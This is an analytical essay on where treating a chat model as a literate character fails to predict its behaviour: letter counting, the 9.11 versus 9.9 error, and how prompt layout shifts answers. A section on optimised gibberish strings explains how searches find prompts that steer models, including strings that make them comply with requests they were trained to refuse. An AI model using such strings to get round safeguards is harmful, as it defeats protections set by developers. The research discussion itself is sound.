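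By late 2025 the leading models could correctly answer how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". But in tests on 16 November 2025, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still got variants of the question wrong. Misspelling "strawberry" with an extra "r" and adding a remark in brackets was enough to make Gemini answer incorrectly. These are a few hand-picked examples, so they don't give an error rate. The paper also presents signs from January 2026 that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. If so, a correct answer is poor evidence that a model can count letters in other words.

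In *SubTokenTest*, a 2026 benchmark, Hou, Hu and Zhang report that models still struggle to count letters. They argue that this weakness matters in practice because reading a table or a map drawn in text characters requires similar skills.

Qwen3.8-27B passed all three glitch-token tests by Tang and colleagues from October 2026 for most of its vocabulary with reasoning switched off, which gives a rough idea of how well a recent model does without reasoning. The length test requires counting a token's letters but not picking out a particular letter, so the strawberry question may be harder.

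### A literate speaker who miscounts

Anyone who can write a fluent essay can count the r's in "strawberry". A character description that treats the Assistant as a literate speaker therefore predicts the answer "three", but some models answered "two". This error alone doesn't establish an abstraction leak, since a different kind of speaker might make the same mistake.

Many of the counting errors are ones a person might make. Someone in a hurry might answer at a glance and do better after writing the word down, and someone who had learned English entirely by ear might know how to spell only some words. But neither description explains why GPT-4o is worse at locating a letter inside a longer token, because a reader can't see the boundaries between tokens. The errors about position are therefore better candidates for a leak, although token length explains only a small part of them (the correlation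 is −0.25).

The best evidence that the character description breaks down on counting comes from an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who changed how the text was split into tokens but left the text itself alone. The character's beliefs or mood can't explain the resulting seven-point gain. The errors that remained need another explanation. Datta and colleagues offer one for small models that answer directly, but it may not apply to a large model that writes out its reasoning.

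The character description still predicts much of the behaviour. A model asked for a count nearly always gives one, usually a plausible one. In the tests by Datta and colleagues, the likely answers were almost all 1, 2 or 3. The model also shows its working when asked, as a cooperative person would.

The description predicts how chat models respond to oddly split text. When Llama was given pairs of oddly split text and real misspellings, it picked out the misspelling only 55.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Yet it replied fluently to the split text, much as a helpful person answers a message full of typing errors. Base models given the same kind of input copied the apparent errors, and one began its reply with "I aam glade tio hear". When Zheng and colleagues trained a small base model on instructions and responses, it learned to reply fluently too, but only if a template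 marked where the instruction ended and the response began.

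## Why models said 9.11 is larger than 9.9

In 2024, several leading chat models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. IT Services Circle's *Why Large Language Models Mistake 9.11 > 9.9* credits the discovery to Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, who got the wrong answer from GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Goodside asked the question in English and then in Chinese, and most models answered incorrectly unless the numbers came before the question or the wording changed. Among Chinese chatbots, Kimi and ChatGLM gave the wrong answer, while Tencent's Yuanbao and ByteDance's Doubao did not.

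### Readings in which 9.11 comes later

Outside arithmetic, 9.11 often comes after 9.9. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, 11 September is later than 9 September, and verse 9:11 of a book of the Bible follows verse 9:9. Training text is full of all three, so a model might apply the wrong convention to a question about decimals.

Some later models made the opposite mistake. When the software company 16x Eval asked which version is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9 and explained its answer by comparing the two as decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 9.11, but its explanation also confused versions with decimals.

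Another explanation is tokenization. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey by Ni (2026), reports that tokenizers often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". If the network then compares the last tokens as whole numbers, it will judge 9.11 to be larger because 11 is more than 9. Ni describes this as a comparison "in token-id space", which can't be literally true, because a token's number only selects a row of the embedding table. The network must instead have learned from text that 11 is more than 9, and then misapplied that fact to the digits after the decimal point.

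In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B treats the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. It writes that it is comparing decimals, that 9.11 and 9.8 both start with 9, and that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Written reasoning doesn't always match the computation behind an answer. But nothing in this example suggests that the model read the numbers as software versions, dates or Bible verses, and a child new to decimals could make the same error.

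### Numbers stored digit by digit

How a network represents numbers may explain why it compares them badly. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied the errors of Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. When the model added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in only one digit, it got 6 per cent wrong if they differed in the units digit, 3 per cent if they differed in the tens and 8 per cent if they differed in the hundreds. If the network relied on the overall size of each number, it should have made far fewer errors when the numbers differed by several hundred than when they differed by a few units.

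Levy and Geva suspected that the network stores each digit separately. To test this, they placed the ten possible values of a digit *t* around a circle:

circle(*t*) = (cos(2π*t* / 10), sin(2π*t* / 10))

They then trained a probe for each digit to predict its point on the circle from the network's activations. On numbers left out of training, the probes got every digit right about 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, which gives each digit its own token. A single probe for the whole number, using a circle with 2,000 positions, was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

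They also edited the activations. Moving a digit halfway round its circle changes it by 5, so moving the 7 in 375 should give 325. When Llama was then asked to add zero to the number, it gave exactly the intended result in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and something close in about half. So the model uses these digit representations, but probably not only these.

The experiments covered only whole numbers, so applying their results to decimals is an extrapolation. Storing digits separately also isn't enough to cause the error. A network that lined up the digits from the decimal point would compare the first 1 in 9.11 with the second 9 in 9.9 and get the answer right. The error requires lining up the digits from the right, as one does with whole numbers.

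Language models do misalign digits when adding. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that two kinds of mistake together account for 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's addition errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models either shift one of the numbers sideways or misjudge a carry when the digits sum to 9 or 10. The shifts often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, which may be because some tokens hold several digits.

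Networks also encode the rough size of numbers, although this may be too rough to tell which of 9.9 and 9.11 is larger. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) trained probes to estimate magnitudes in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Comparing two numbers by these estimates was no better than guessing when one was less than about 15% larger than the other (a base-2 log ratio below 0.2), and 9.9 is only about 9% larger than 9.11. The test paired ordinary numbers with scientific notation, such as 580 with 5.7 × 10², so the limit for two decimals may differ.

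### Switching off the verse neurons

The Bible explanation comes from an early experiment on Llama-3.1-8B by Meng, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce. In October 2024 they presented *Monitor*, a tool that shows which neurons are active while a model answers and what kind of text each responds to. The model got 55 per cent of 1,280 decimal comparisons right. When they switched off 500 neurons described as relating to Bible verses, accuracy rose to 76 per cent. Switching off random sets of neurons left accuracy between 54 and 57 per cent.

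With this many comparisons, chance alone would move the score by only about three points either way, so the gain is real, and it removes nearly half of the errors. The result also came from changing only activations, which is the kind of evidence the test for an abstraction leak requires.

The gain is harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues suggested that suppressing any distracting concept might help, even one unrelated to verses. The random sets don't rule this out, because many randomly chosen neurons are probably inactive when the model compares decimals, and switching off an inactive neuron changes nothing. A stricter control would switch off 500 neurons that are as active as the verse neurons but respond to something irrelevant, such as cooking.

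### One question in two formats

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the instruction-tuned version of the same model and found that the error depends on how the prompt is laid out. At temperature 0, the model said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the question stood between "Q:" and "A:", and usually also in the model's chat template. When the question was simply followed by "Answer:", the model chose 9.8. (Format also affects how models answer questions about their values.)

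Sandoval converted the activations after each of the 32 layers into next-token probabilities, as if the network had stopped there, to find where the two runs diverge. The difference became obvious at layer 25, where the plain prompt made "9" the top prediction, while the question-and-answer prompt gave "both" 36.5 per cent and "9" only 0.3 per cent. Copying the layer 25 activations from the plain run into the question-and-answer run produced gibberish made of slashes and "php". But copying only the output of the attention step at layer 10 corrected the answer, and copying it in the other direction caused the error in the plain format. The same procedure failed at layers 9 and 11.

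Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials and calculates a confidence interval of 99.7 to 100 per cent. That calculation assumes independent trials. At temperature 0, repeating a prompt should give the same answer every time, so a thousand repeats say little more than one. Different pairs of numbers are better evidence, and the paper has five:

| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | Transplant |
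|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | repairs the error |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | fails |

The error appears in two pairs, and the repair works in one. Sandoval's text nevertheless says that the transplant succeeds whenever the error occurs.

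The table also fits poorly with the explanations above. If the model compared the digits after the point as whole numbers, it should have failed on all five pairs, since 12 is more than 7, 85 is more than 9 and 25 is more than 4. It should also have failed on all five if it read them as version numbers. Both failures involve ".11", so something about that string might matter, but two cases are far too few to tell.

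Sandoval claims that transplanting any eight even-numbered attention heads, out of the 32 parallel units that make up each attention step, repairs the error, while transplanting seven even-numbered heads or any number of odd-numbered ones does nothing. This would be strange, because nothing in training treats an even-numbered head differently from its neighbours. The evidence comes from one model, and the paper's account is inconsistent. Sandoval writes in the introduction that the repair needs all 32 heads. Sandoval also describes testing every combination of the 16 even heads 50 times each, which would take over three million runs, but gives the total number of trials as more than 3,000.

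An appendix also contradicts the main text by listing the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works. Another appendix gives error rates such as 95 and 85 per cent for models run ten times each, although ten runs can only give multiples of 10 per cent. The dependence on format is plausible and easy to check, but the details of the mechanism need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

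### Finding an error and correcting it

In Sandoval's experiment, the error became visible at a different layer from the one where a transplant could fix it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, November 2026), a larger study, examined this gap with a different mistake, the wrong plus or minus sign. It tested five open models on determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts. In one determinant, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus where a plus belonged, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and got 323 instead of 83.

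For each such error, they replayed the model's own solution up to the wrong sign and measured how strongly each layer favoured it:

lead = *z*(sign written) − *z*(other sign)

In all five models, this lead, measured in logits, peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70 to 100 per cent of the errors, depending on the model and task. The same was mostly true of correct signs.

Agarwal and colleagues then tried to change the sign by finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to writing a minus and subtracting it at the late layers that contributed most. On new cases, this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B's integrations, but only about 4 per cent of those in Phi-4, whose errors were the most consistently located of all. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contribute to writing the sign, and on determinants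 the written sign has a median lead of 17.8 logits, which at a temperature of 1 gives odds of about 54 million to one in its favour.

Even where the method works, it removes minus signs whether or not they are correct. On determinants, the same subtraction replaced 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs with wrong signs and left all 72 of its correct plus signs unchanged.

This is a reason for caution about the verse neurons. If switching them off only made Llama favour the number with fewer digits, it would do better on 9.9 and 9.11 but worse on 9.1 and 9.85, where the longer number is larger. Overall accuracy could still rise, depending on the mix of pairs. To show that the neurons cause a misreading, researchers would have to check which answers changed as well as how many.

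### Did the Assistant take the numbers for verses?

"It took the numbers for Bible verses" is an ordinary character description. It attributes a mistaken belief to the Assistant, and the wrong answer follows reasonably from that belief. If the description were correct, the error would not count as a leak.

But a belief has to predict more than the one odd answer. Someone who thought 9.8 and 9.11 were verses would say so if asked what they were, and would be puzzled if asked to subtract one from the other. They would also say 8.12 is larger than 8.7, because verse 8:12 comes after 8:7, but Llama got that pair right in both of Sandoval's formats. In its written reasoning, Qwen even labeled the numbers as decimals and still went wrong.

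The neurons are weak evidence of a belief because a concept can be active without a belief that it applies. A person who sees "9.11" may think of the attacks of 11 September and still know that it is a decimal in a maths exercise. The association might slow the person down or cause a slip, and the Transluce result fits that kind of interference as well as it fits a belief. For now, the verse reading is best treated as a fact about the model's features.

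Yuchi and colleagues found a related mismatch on their mixed-notation questions. A probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified the larger number 95 per cent of the time, but the model's answers were right only 55 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It would be odd to say the Assistant knew the answer and withheld it. On the interpretationist view, answers this close to chance don't reveal a settled belief. Two other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always named whichever number came second.

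The same researchers found that models compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation. So the trouble with 9.8 and 9.11 must depend on the pair, the prompt or both, rather than on a general inability to compare decimals. The format effect is the best candidate for a leak, since the punctuation around a question shouldn't change what a careful speaker knows about decimals. If the two formats instead evoked different characters, say a forum user and a textbook, the forum user would have to be good at 8.12 and bad at 9.11, which is no more natural than the original error. The error fits the view of Marks and colleagues that most strange mistakes come from the network's limits.

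### How current models do

Recent models generally get the famous question right. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll by a software vendor, all four models answered correctly, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Opper's *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?* asked in Japanese whether 9.8 is smaller than 9.11, and GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all correctly answered no. Gemini's answer included the point that 9.11 would be the later version if these were software versions. Each model gave only one answer, and the question has been widely discussed online since 2024, so, as with "strawberry", these results are weak evidence about other numbers.

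Models still make mistakes on longer decimals. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on numbers of increasing length and found that Claude stayed accurate on much longer decimals than the other two did. Ni attributes the difference to their tokenizers, but the models differ in many other ways and Ni didn't test the tokenizers separately.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, is the broadest recent test. It consists of easy questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, in groups of four close variants. One category covers size comparisons, arithmetic, sorting and string editing. A model passes a group only if it answers each variant correctly on all four attempts. In this category, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98.3 per cent of the groups and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 83.3 per cent, while the small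 GPT-6 Luna passed 30 per cent.

Much of this reliability comes from reasoning before answering. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score in the same category fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent.

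## Meaningless strings that steer a model

The layout around a question about decimals can change a model's answer, but a person can still read the question. Researchers have also found prompts that look like noise to people but affect a model much as an instruction does. One starts with "Produ bundcules", contains some Cyrillic and ends with "of stars efect". The open chat model Vicuna-7B responds to it roughly as it does to "Describe the star formation process."

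A program searches for these strings by altering a prompt piece by piece and looking for changes that bring the model's output closer to a target.

### Garbled twins of ordinary prompts

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled substitutes for 100 ordinary instructions. They had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each instruction, then looked for another prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

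*D* = mean over answers *a* of [log *P*(*a* | original) − log *P*(*a* | substitute)]

The answers are ones the model gives to the original prompt, and *D* is zero if each answer is equally likely after either prompt. GPT-4 read the same 100 answers and guessed what the prompt had been. Its guess for the star prompt, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3, while the garbled string scored 4.4. If the logarithms are natural, a typical answer is about 80 times less probable after the garbled string than after the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. These ratios multiply small differences over every token of a long answer, so the model could still give a sensible reply about stars after GPT-4's question.

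The garbled prompt was a closer match than GPT-4's guess in 92 per cent of cases. That is less surprising given that the search started from GPT-4's guess and tried to improve it by the same measure that decided the winner. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, the garbled prompt won only 54 per cent of the time, which still made it about as good a substitute as GPT-4's fluent guess. Rewarding fluent wording during the search made the prompts easier to read but a worse match.

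### What a model finds in the noise

Many of the garbled prompts still contain recognizable words. The substitute for "Name two ways to aerate soil", for example, contains "aerate soil", so a patient reader could guess its topic. This raises the question of how much of the effect comes from these leftover words.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested this more directly. They searched for garbled versions of short texts that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could translate back into the original. They then asked ordinary questions about the garbled texts. Some of the texts gave facts about things that don't exist, so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple maths problems. As a control, they shuffled the words of each original and added exclamation marks, which is also how the search begins. The figures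 are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: garbled | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average of five models not used in the search | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

The shuffled texts contain all the original words, so keywords alone can't explain why the garbled texts do better. The search must have found a helpful order or helpful extra tokens. A person might recognise some of the added tokens as hints, such as "#GM" in the garbled sentence about the share price of a company called GoldMine. But the original words are still important. When Duan and colleagues excluded them from the search, the results were much worse.

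In Llama 3 8B, removing a token that came from the original text usually changed the final activations more than removing a junk token. The activations for garbled and original texts also became more alike once the model reached the relevant words of the question, which resembles how a person uses a question to make sense of a smudged note. Base models could also make sense of garbled text, although less well. Given eight worked examples, Llama 3 8B's base model solved 42 per cent of the garbled maths problems and 87 per cent of the originals.

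Duan and colleagues also trained three base models to follow instructions, using garbled instructions paired with normal answers. In a standard comparison of chat models, the resulting models won 49.78, 47.13 and 52.22 per cent of contests against the same base models trained on readable instructions, where 50 per cent is a tie. Models can learn a great deal from the normal answers alone, so these results don't mean that they learned everything from the garbled text. On a separate set of benchmarks, Gemma 2 9B scored 60.5 per cent after training on garbled instructions and 58.2 per cent after training on blank ones. Llama 3 70B scored 74.8 and 63.1 per cent, and this wider gap is better evidence that the garbled instructions carried usable information.

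Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analysed 208 such strings, each ten tokens long, that made the base model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a passage of normal English. About a fifth of the tokens could be deleted without changing the continuation. Others were filler that many unrelated tokens could replace. A few were keywords with only a handful of substitutes, usually related in meaning. The last token mattered most, and it often led naturally into the continuation. For example, one string contains "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, and the model continues it with a line from a film review.

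Replacing a keyword sometimes changed the continuation in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". But the strings were more than lists of keywords, because shuffling the tokens before the last one usually ruined the effect.

By contrast, Melamed and colleagues had found that replacing single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word generally changed the output more for garbled prompts than for normal ones. The two results are compatible, since a strange placeholder may change the output where an ordinary substitute would not. Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that, on average, they could delete 61 per cent of the tokens in a passage of normal English without changing what Pythia wrote next. The passages were about four times as long as the garbled strings, so the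 results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Pythia's output depends on only some of the tokens in normal text, as it does with garbled strings.

### Gibberish that changes test scores

A string can also change how well a model does an unrelated task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, placed irrelevant instructions before benchmark questions and searched for the ones that raised scores. Some were readable, and others were mostly digits, punctuation and clusters of consonants. With gibberish, Qwen3.5-27B answered 55.19 per cent of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 41.11 per cent with the best of seven standard prompts.

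Some of this gain may have come from a few English words left in the gibberish, which specified how to present the answer. With the standard prompts, the same model also scored only 47 to 83 per cent on school maths problems, which is strangely low. If a marking program rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, a prompt that specifies the form will appear to make the model better at science. The science test also appears, from its scores, to have had only 90 questions, so chance alone could move each score by about five points.

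Gibberish was less effective when the target was specific. Readable prompts on the theme of coming first, which never told Qwen3.5-27B to choose option A, made it do so 99.73 per cent of the time, compared with 56.67 per cent for gibberish. Gibberish can apparently shift a model's general way of answering more easily than it can convey a particular instruction.

### A fault or a learned pattern

There are two main explanations for why meaningless strings can steer a model. One is that the string exploits a fault in the network unrelated to meaning. The other is that it contains real statistical patterns the model learned from its training data but people don't notice. The same disagreement arose earlier over adversarial images, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them.

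Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for learned patterns. Suppose a classifier has to sort images *x* into two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is useful if it tends to agree with the class, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst small change *δ* that an adversary can make:

useful: E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

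robustly useful: E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0

Here E is the average over images. Training rewards every useful feature, including fragile ones that meet only the first condition. An adversary can reverse a fragile feature without changing anything a person would notice.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered training photographs so that a classifier mistook each one for another class, then relabelled them to match the mistake. A photograph labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on normal ones from ten classes. It got 63.3 per cent right when the new labels were chosen at random and 43.7 per cent when each class always received the same wrong label. Standard training gives 95.3 per cent and guessing gives 10 per cent. The invisible changes that made the classifier see a cat must therefore have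 contained features that photographs of real cats also have.

Faint traces of visible features are a simpler explanation for some of the success with random labels. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that they could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one such test. Giving each class a fixed wrong label guards against this, because the visible features then point to the wrong class.

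Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples can also be bugs specific to one network. He searched for changes to images that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These changes fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. Changes found in the usual way fooled the new network 52.1 per cent of the time. A network trained on Nakkiran's altered images classified only 2.5 per cent of normal pictures correctly, so the changes contained nothing useful about the real classes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never claimed adversarial examples couldn't be bugs. Their point was that fixing the bugs would not remove the problem.

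A more recent account combines parts of both. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions of different features overlap. If an input raises feature *i* by *δ*ᵢ, and that feature overlaps with a target feature by *ε*ᵢ, the target changes by

Σᵢ *δ*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ

Each term may be negligible, but a search can find a string whose terms mostly push in the same direction. In an invented example, a string raises a hundred features by 0.05 each, and each feature has an overlap of 0.1 with the target, so together they add 0.5 to it. These are real features that the model learned, but their effect on the target is accidental. Gorton and Lewis showed in small artificial networks that more overlap makes a network easier to fool, and that training a network to resist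 being fooled reduces the overlap. For a real image classifier, they had only indirect evidence that such training reduces overlap, and no evidence that overlap makes the classifier easier to fool.

None of these experiments used text. Tokens can't change by imperceptible amounts, so applying the results to garbled prompts is an analogy.

### What transfer suggests

If a string works because of a peculiarity of one network, it should fail on others, as Nakkiran's images did. A string that relies on patterns in the training data should often transfer, because other models trained on similar data may have learned the same patterns.

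Melamed and colleagues gave their 100 garbled prompts, found with Vicuna-7B, to other models and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Gemini Pro faithfully answered the original request behind 75 of the prompts, GPT-4 62 and Claude 3 Haiku 36. The garbled texts from Duan and colleagues also transferred. These results suggest that such prompts work through learned patterns rather than the peculiarities of one network. However, the prompts found by Batorski and colleagues generally transferred poorly, even between tasks. OLMo-3-7B solved 90 per cent of school maths problems with a prompt found for those problems, but only 14 per cent with one found for medical questions. These prompts may depend on quirks of one model and one test.

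Transfer is still weak evidence about what happens inside a network, because two models can behave alike without using the same features. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that two networks computing the same function must respond identically to every input, even if their internal representations differ. A change to the input therefore transfers perfectly between them, but a change to the activations usually does not. Transfer could also come from a fault that models share because they were trained on much the same web pages.

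Part of the transfer probably comes from leftover readable words, such as "aerate soil". For the rest, the learned-pattern view implies that calling a string meaningless reflects the reader's limits as much as the string's content. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss such patterns in images because their perception is less acute, or because they can't grasp details spread across a whole picture. Nobody has yet identified comparable patterns in garbled text.

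### No reason to act differently

Some strings of this kind make models comply with requests that their developers trained them to refuse. This is hard to explain in terms of character. A person who has declined a request might give in to an argument, a threat or flattery, but a meaningless string contains none of these. Marks and colleagues doubt that the network predicts a more willing Assistant when a request contains such a string. They think the string exploits bugs in the network that make it portray the Assistant badly, much as a drunk author might write a character badly.

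Researchers need a long search to find a meaningless string that steers a model. If noise confused the Assistant and made it suggestible, almost any such string should work. An explanation based on confusion would also need the Assistant to have a weakness for those particular tokens, which is not a trait anyone would recognise in a person.

These cases clearly meet two of the three conditions for an abstraction leak, because the character description gives the wrong prediction and no plausible change to the character fixes the error. The third condition, a lower-level fact that gives the right prediction, is harder to establish because a search through the network's own probabilities can find a string that works without revealing why. Harmless garbled prompts are often not leaks. For example, a helpful person who made out "aerate soil" in a jumble of letters would probably offer advice about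 soil.

The character description also quickly becomes useful again, because the first few words of a reply strongly constrain the rest. Marks and colleagues note that once a reply has begun compliantly, the network infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly. Similarly, if a harmless reply opens with "Stars form when", someone who saw only those words could predict the rest from what a well-read assistant would say, without knowing that the prompt was gibberish.

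## Prompt format, answer order and claims about a model's values

The layout of a questionnaire can change a model's answers. This matters because many claims about a model's character come from questionnaires. Researchers have given models personality tests, political quizzes and opinion surveys written for people, and concluded that a model is agreeable, left-wing or closer to one country's values than another's.

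### How a model fills in a form

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the usual method of giving a model a survey question. The prompt consists of "Question:", the question, the possible answers on separate lines marked A, B and so on, and "Answer:". Researchers take the model's next-token probabilities for the letters and rescale them to add up to one. If A and B are the only options and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the recorded response is 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B. Other researchers let the model write a reply and look for one of the options in it.

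Whoever writes a questionnaire for a model chooses the order of the answers, their labels, the punctuation, the exact wording, and whether the model may decline to choose. A person with a settled opinion should give much the same answer whichever choices are made.

Results also depend on how researchers read the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the probabilities of the answer letters with the model's written replies. Where the two disagreed, the written replies were more robust to reordering the answer options, according to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models. Some of the instability in published results may therefore not affect users, who see only the reply.

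### Layout and letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of layout on tasks with right answers. On each of 53 tasks, they tried ten random but equivalent formats that differed in separators, capitals, spaces and numbering style. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. No format was best for every model, so the choice of format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14 per cent of the time.

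Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on multiple-choice exams. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, LLaMA-30B normally scored 53.1 per cent. It scored 68.2 per cent when the right answer was always A and 41.2 per cent when it was always D.

A model might be biased toward the letter "A" or toward whichever option comes first. To separate these biases, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters so that, for example, "B" could label the first option. For GPT-3.5, this hardly changed the imbalance between letters (the standard deviation of accuracy across them went from 5.5 to 5.1 points). Removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer reduced the standard deviation to 1.0, so most of the bias came from the letters. Position still mattered in some other models. Telling GPT-3.5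 that the options were in random order didn't reduce the bias.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving the right answer with newer models. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst position on MMLU, with the two older models from Zheng and colleagues for comparison:

| Model | Direct answer | After "Let's think step by step" |
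|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models with a long reasoning mode are nearly unaffected. Without that mode, even a large model can have trouble. GPT-5.2's gap on the Chinese version of the exam was 20.8 points, although the prompt told it to think step by step.

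Exam results probably understate how much answer order affects surveys. *Bits or permutations?* cites a 2026 test of four commercial models that detected position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 per cent. A model that answers nearly every question correctly has little room to show a bias. Questions about values have no right answer to outweigh a bias towards a particular letter, so a model that gives the same exam answers when the options are reordered may still change its answers in a survey.

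### A model that picks A 70 per cent of the time

Suppose a model picks option A 70 per cent of the time, whatever option A is. A survey asks whether a town should spend money on parks (A) or libraries (B). The model picks parks 70 per cent of the time, so a survey that uses only this order would report a clear preference for parks. If libraries are listed as A instead, the model picks parks only 30 per cent of the time. The average over both orders is 50 per cent, which is correct, since the model has no preference between parks and libraries.

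Now suppose another model has the same bias towards "A" but also prefers parks by three to one. Zheng and colleagues assume that the two influences multiply:

*P*(letter) ∝ (bias towards the letter) × (preference for the answer it labels)

The bias gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of A. When parks are option A, the odds of picking parks are 3 × 7/3 = 7, a probability of 87.5 per cent. When parks are option B, the odds are 3 × 3/7 = 9/7, a probability of 56.3 per cent.

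| Invented model | Parks is A | Parks is B | Average for parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, bias towards "A" | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Prefers parks, bias towards "A" | 87.5% | 56.3% | 71.9% |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Averaging recovers the direction of the preference but slightly understates it, because the true figure is 75 per cent. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives exactly 3 to 1. With *n* options, researchers can rotate the answers so that each appears once under every letter, and then average:

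*P*(answer) = (1 / *n*) Σ *P*(the letter that labels it)

where the sum runs over the *n* rotations. The last two rows of the table show why the average isn't enough by itself. One model always follows the letter and the other ignores it, yet both average 50 per cent. *Bits or permutations?* therefore also measures how often the chosen answer changes with the order.

### Surveys that measured the form

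Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. They defined a model's bias towards "A" on a question with *k* options as

*P*("A" over all orders) − 1 / *k*

which would be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for the invented model. Every real model had a substantial bias. They then averaged over all possible orders, or a large sample of them. Base models now gave almost equal weight to every answer, even when asked whether they had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no. Models trained as assistants varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

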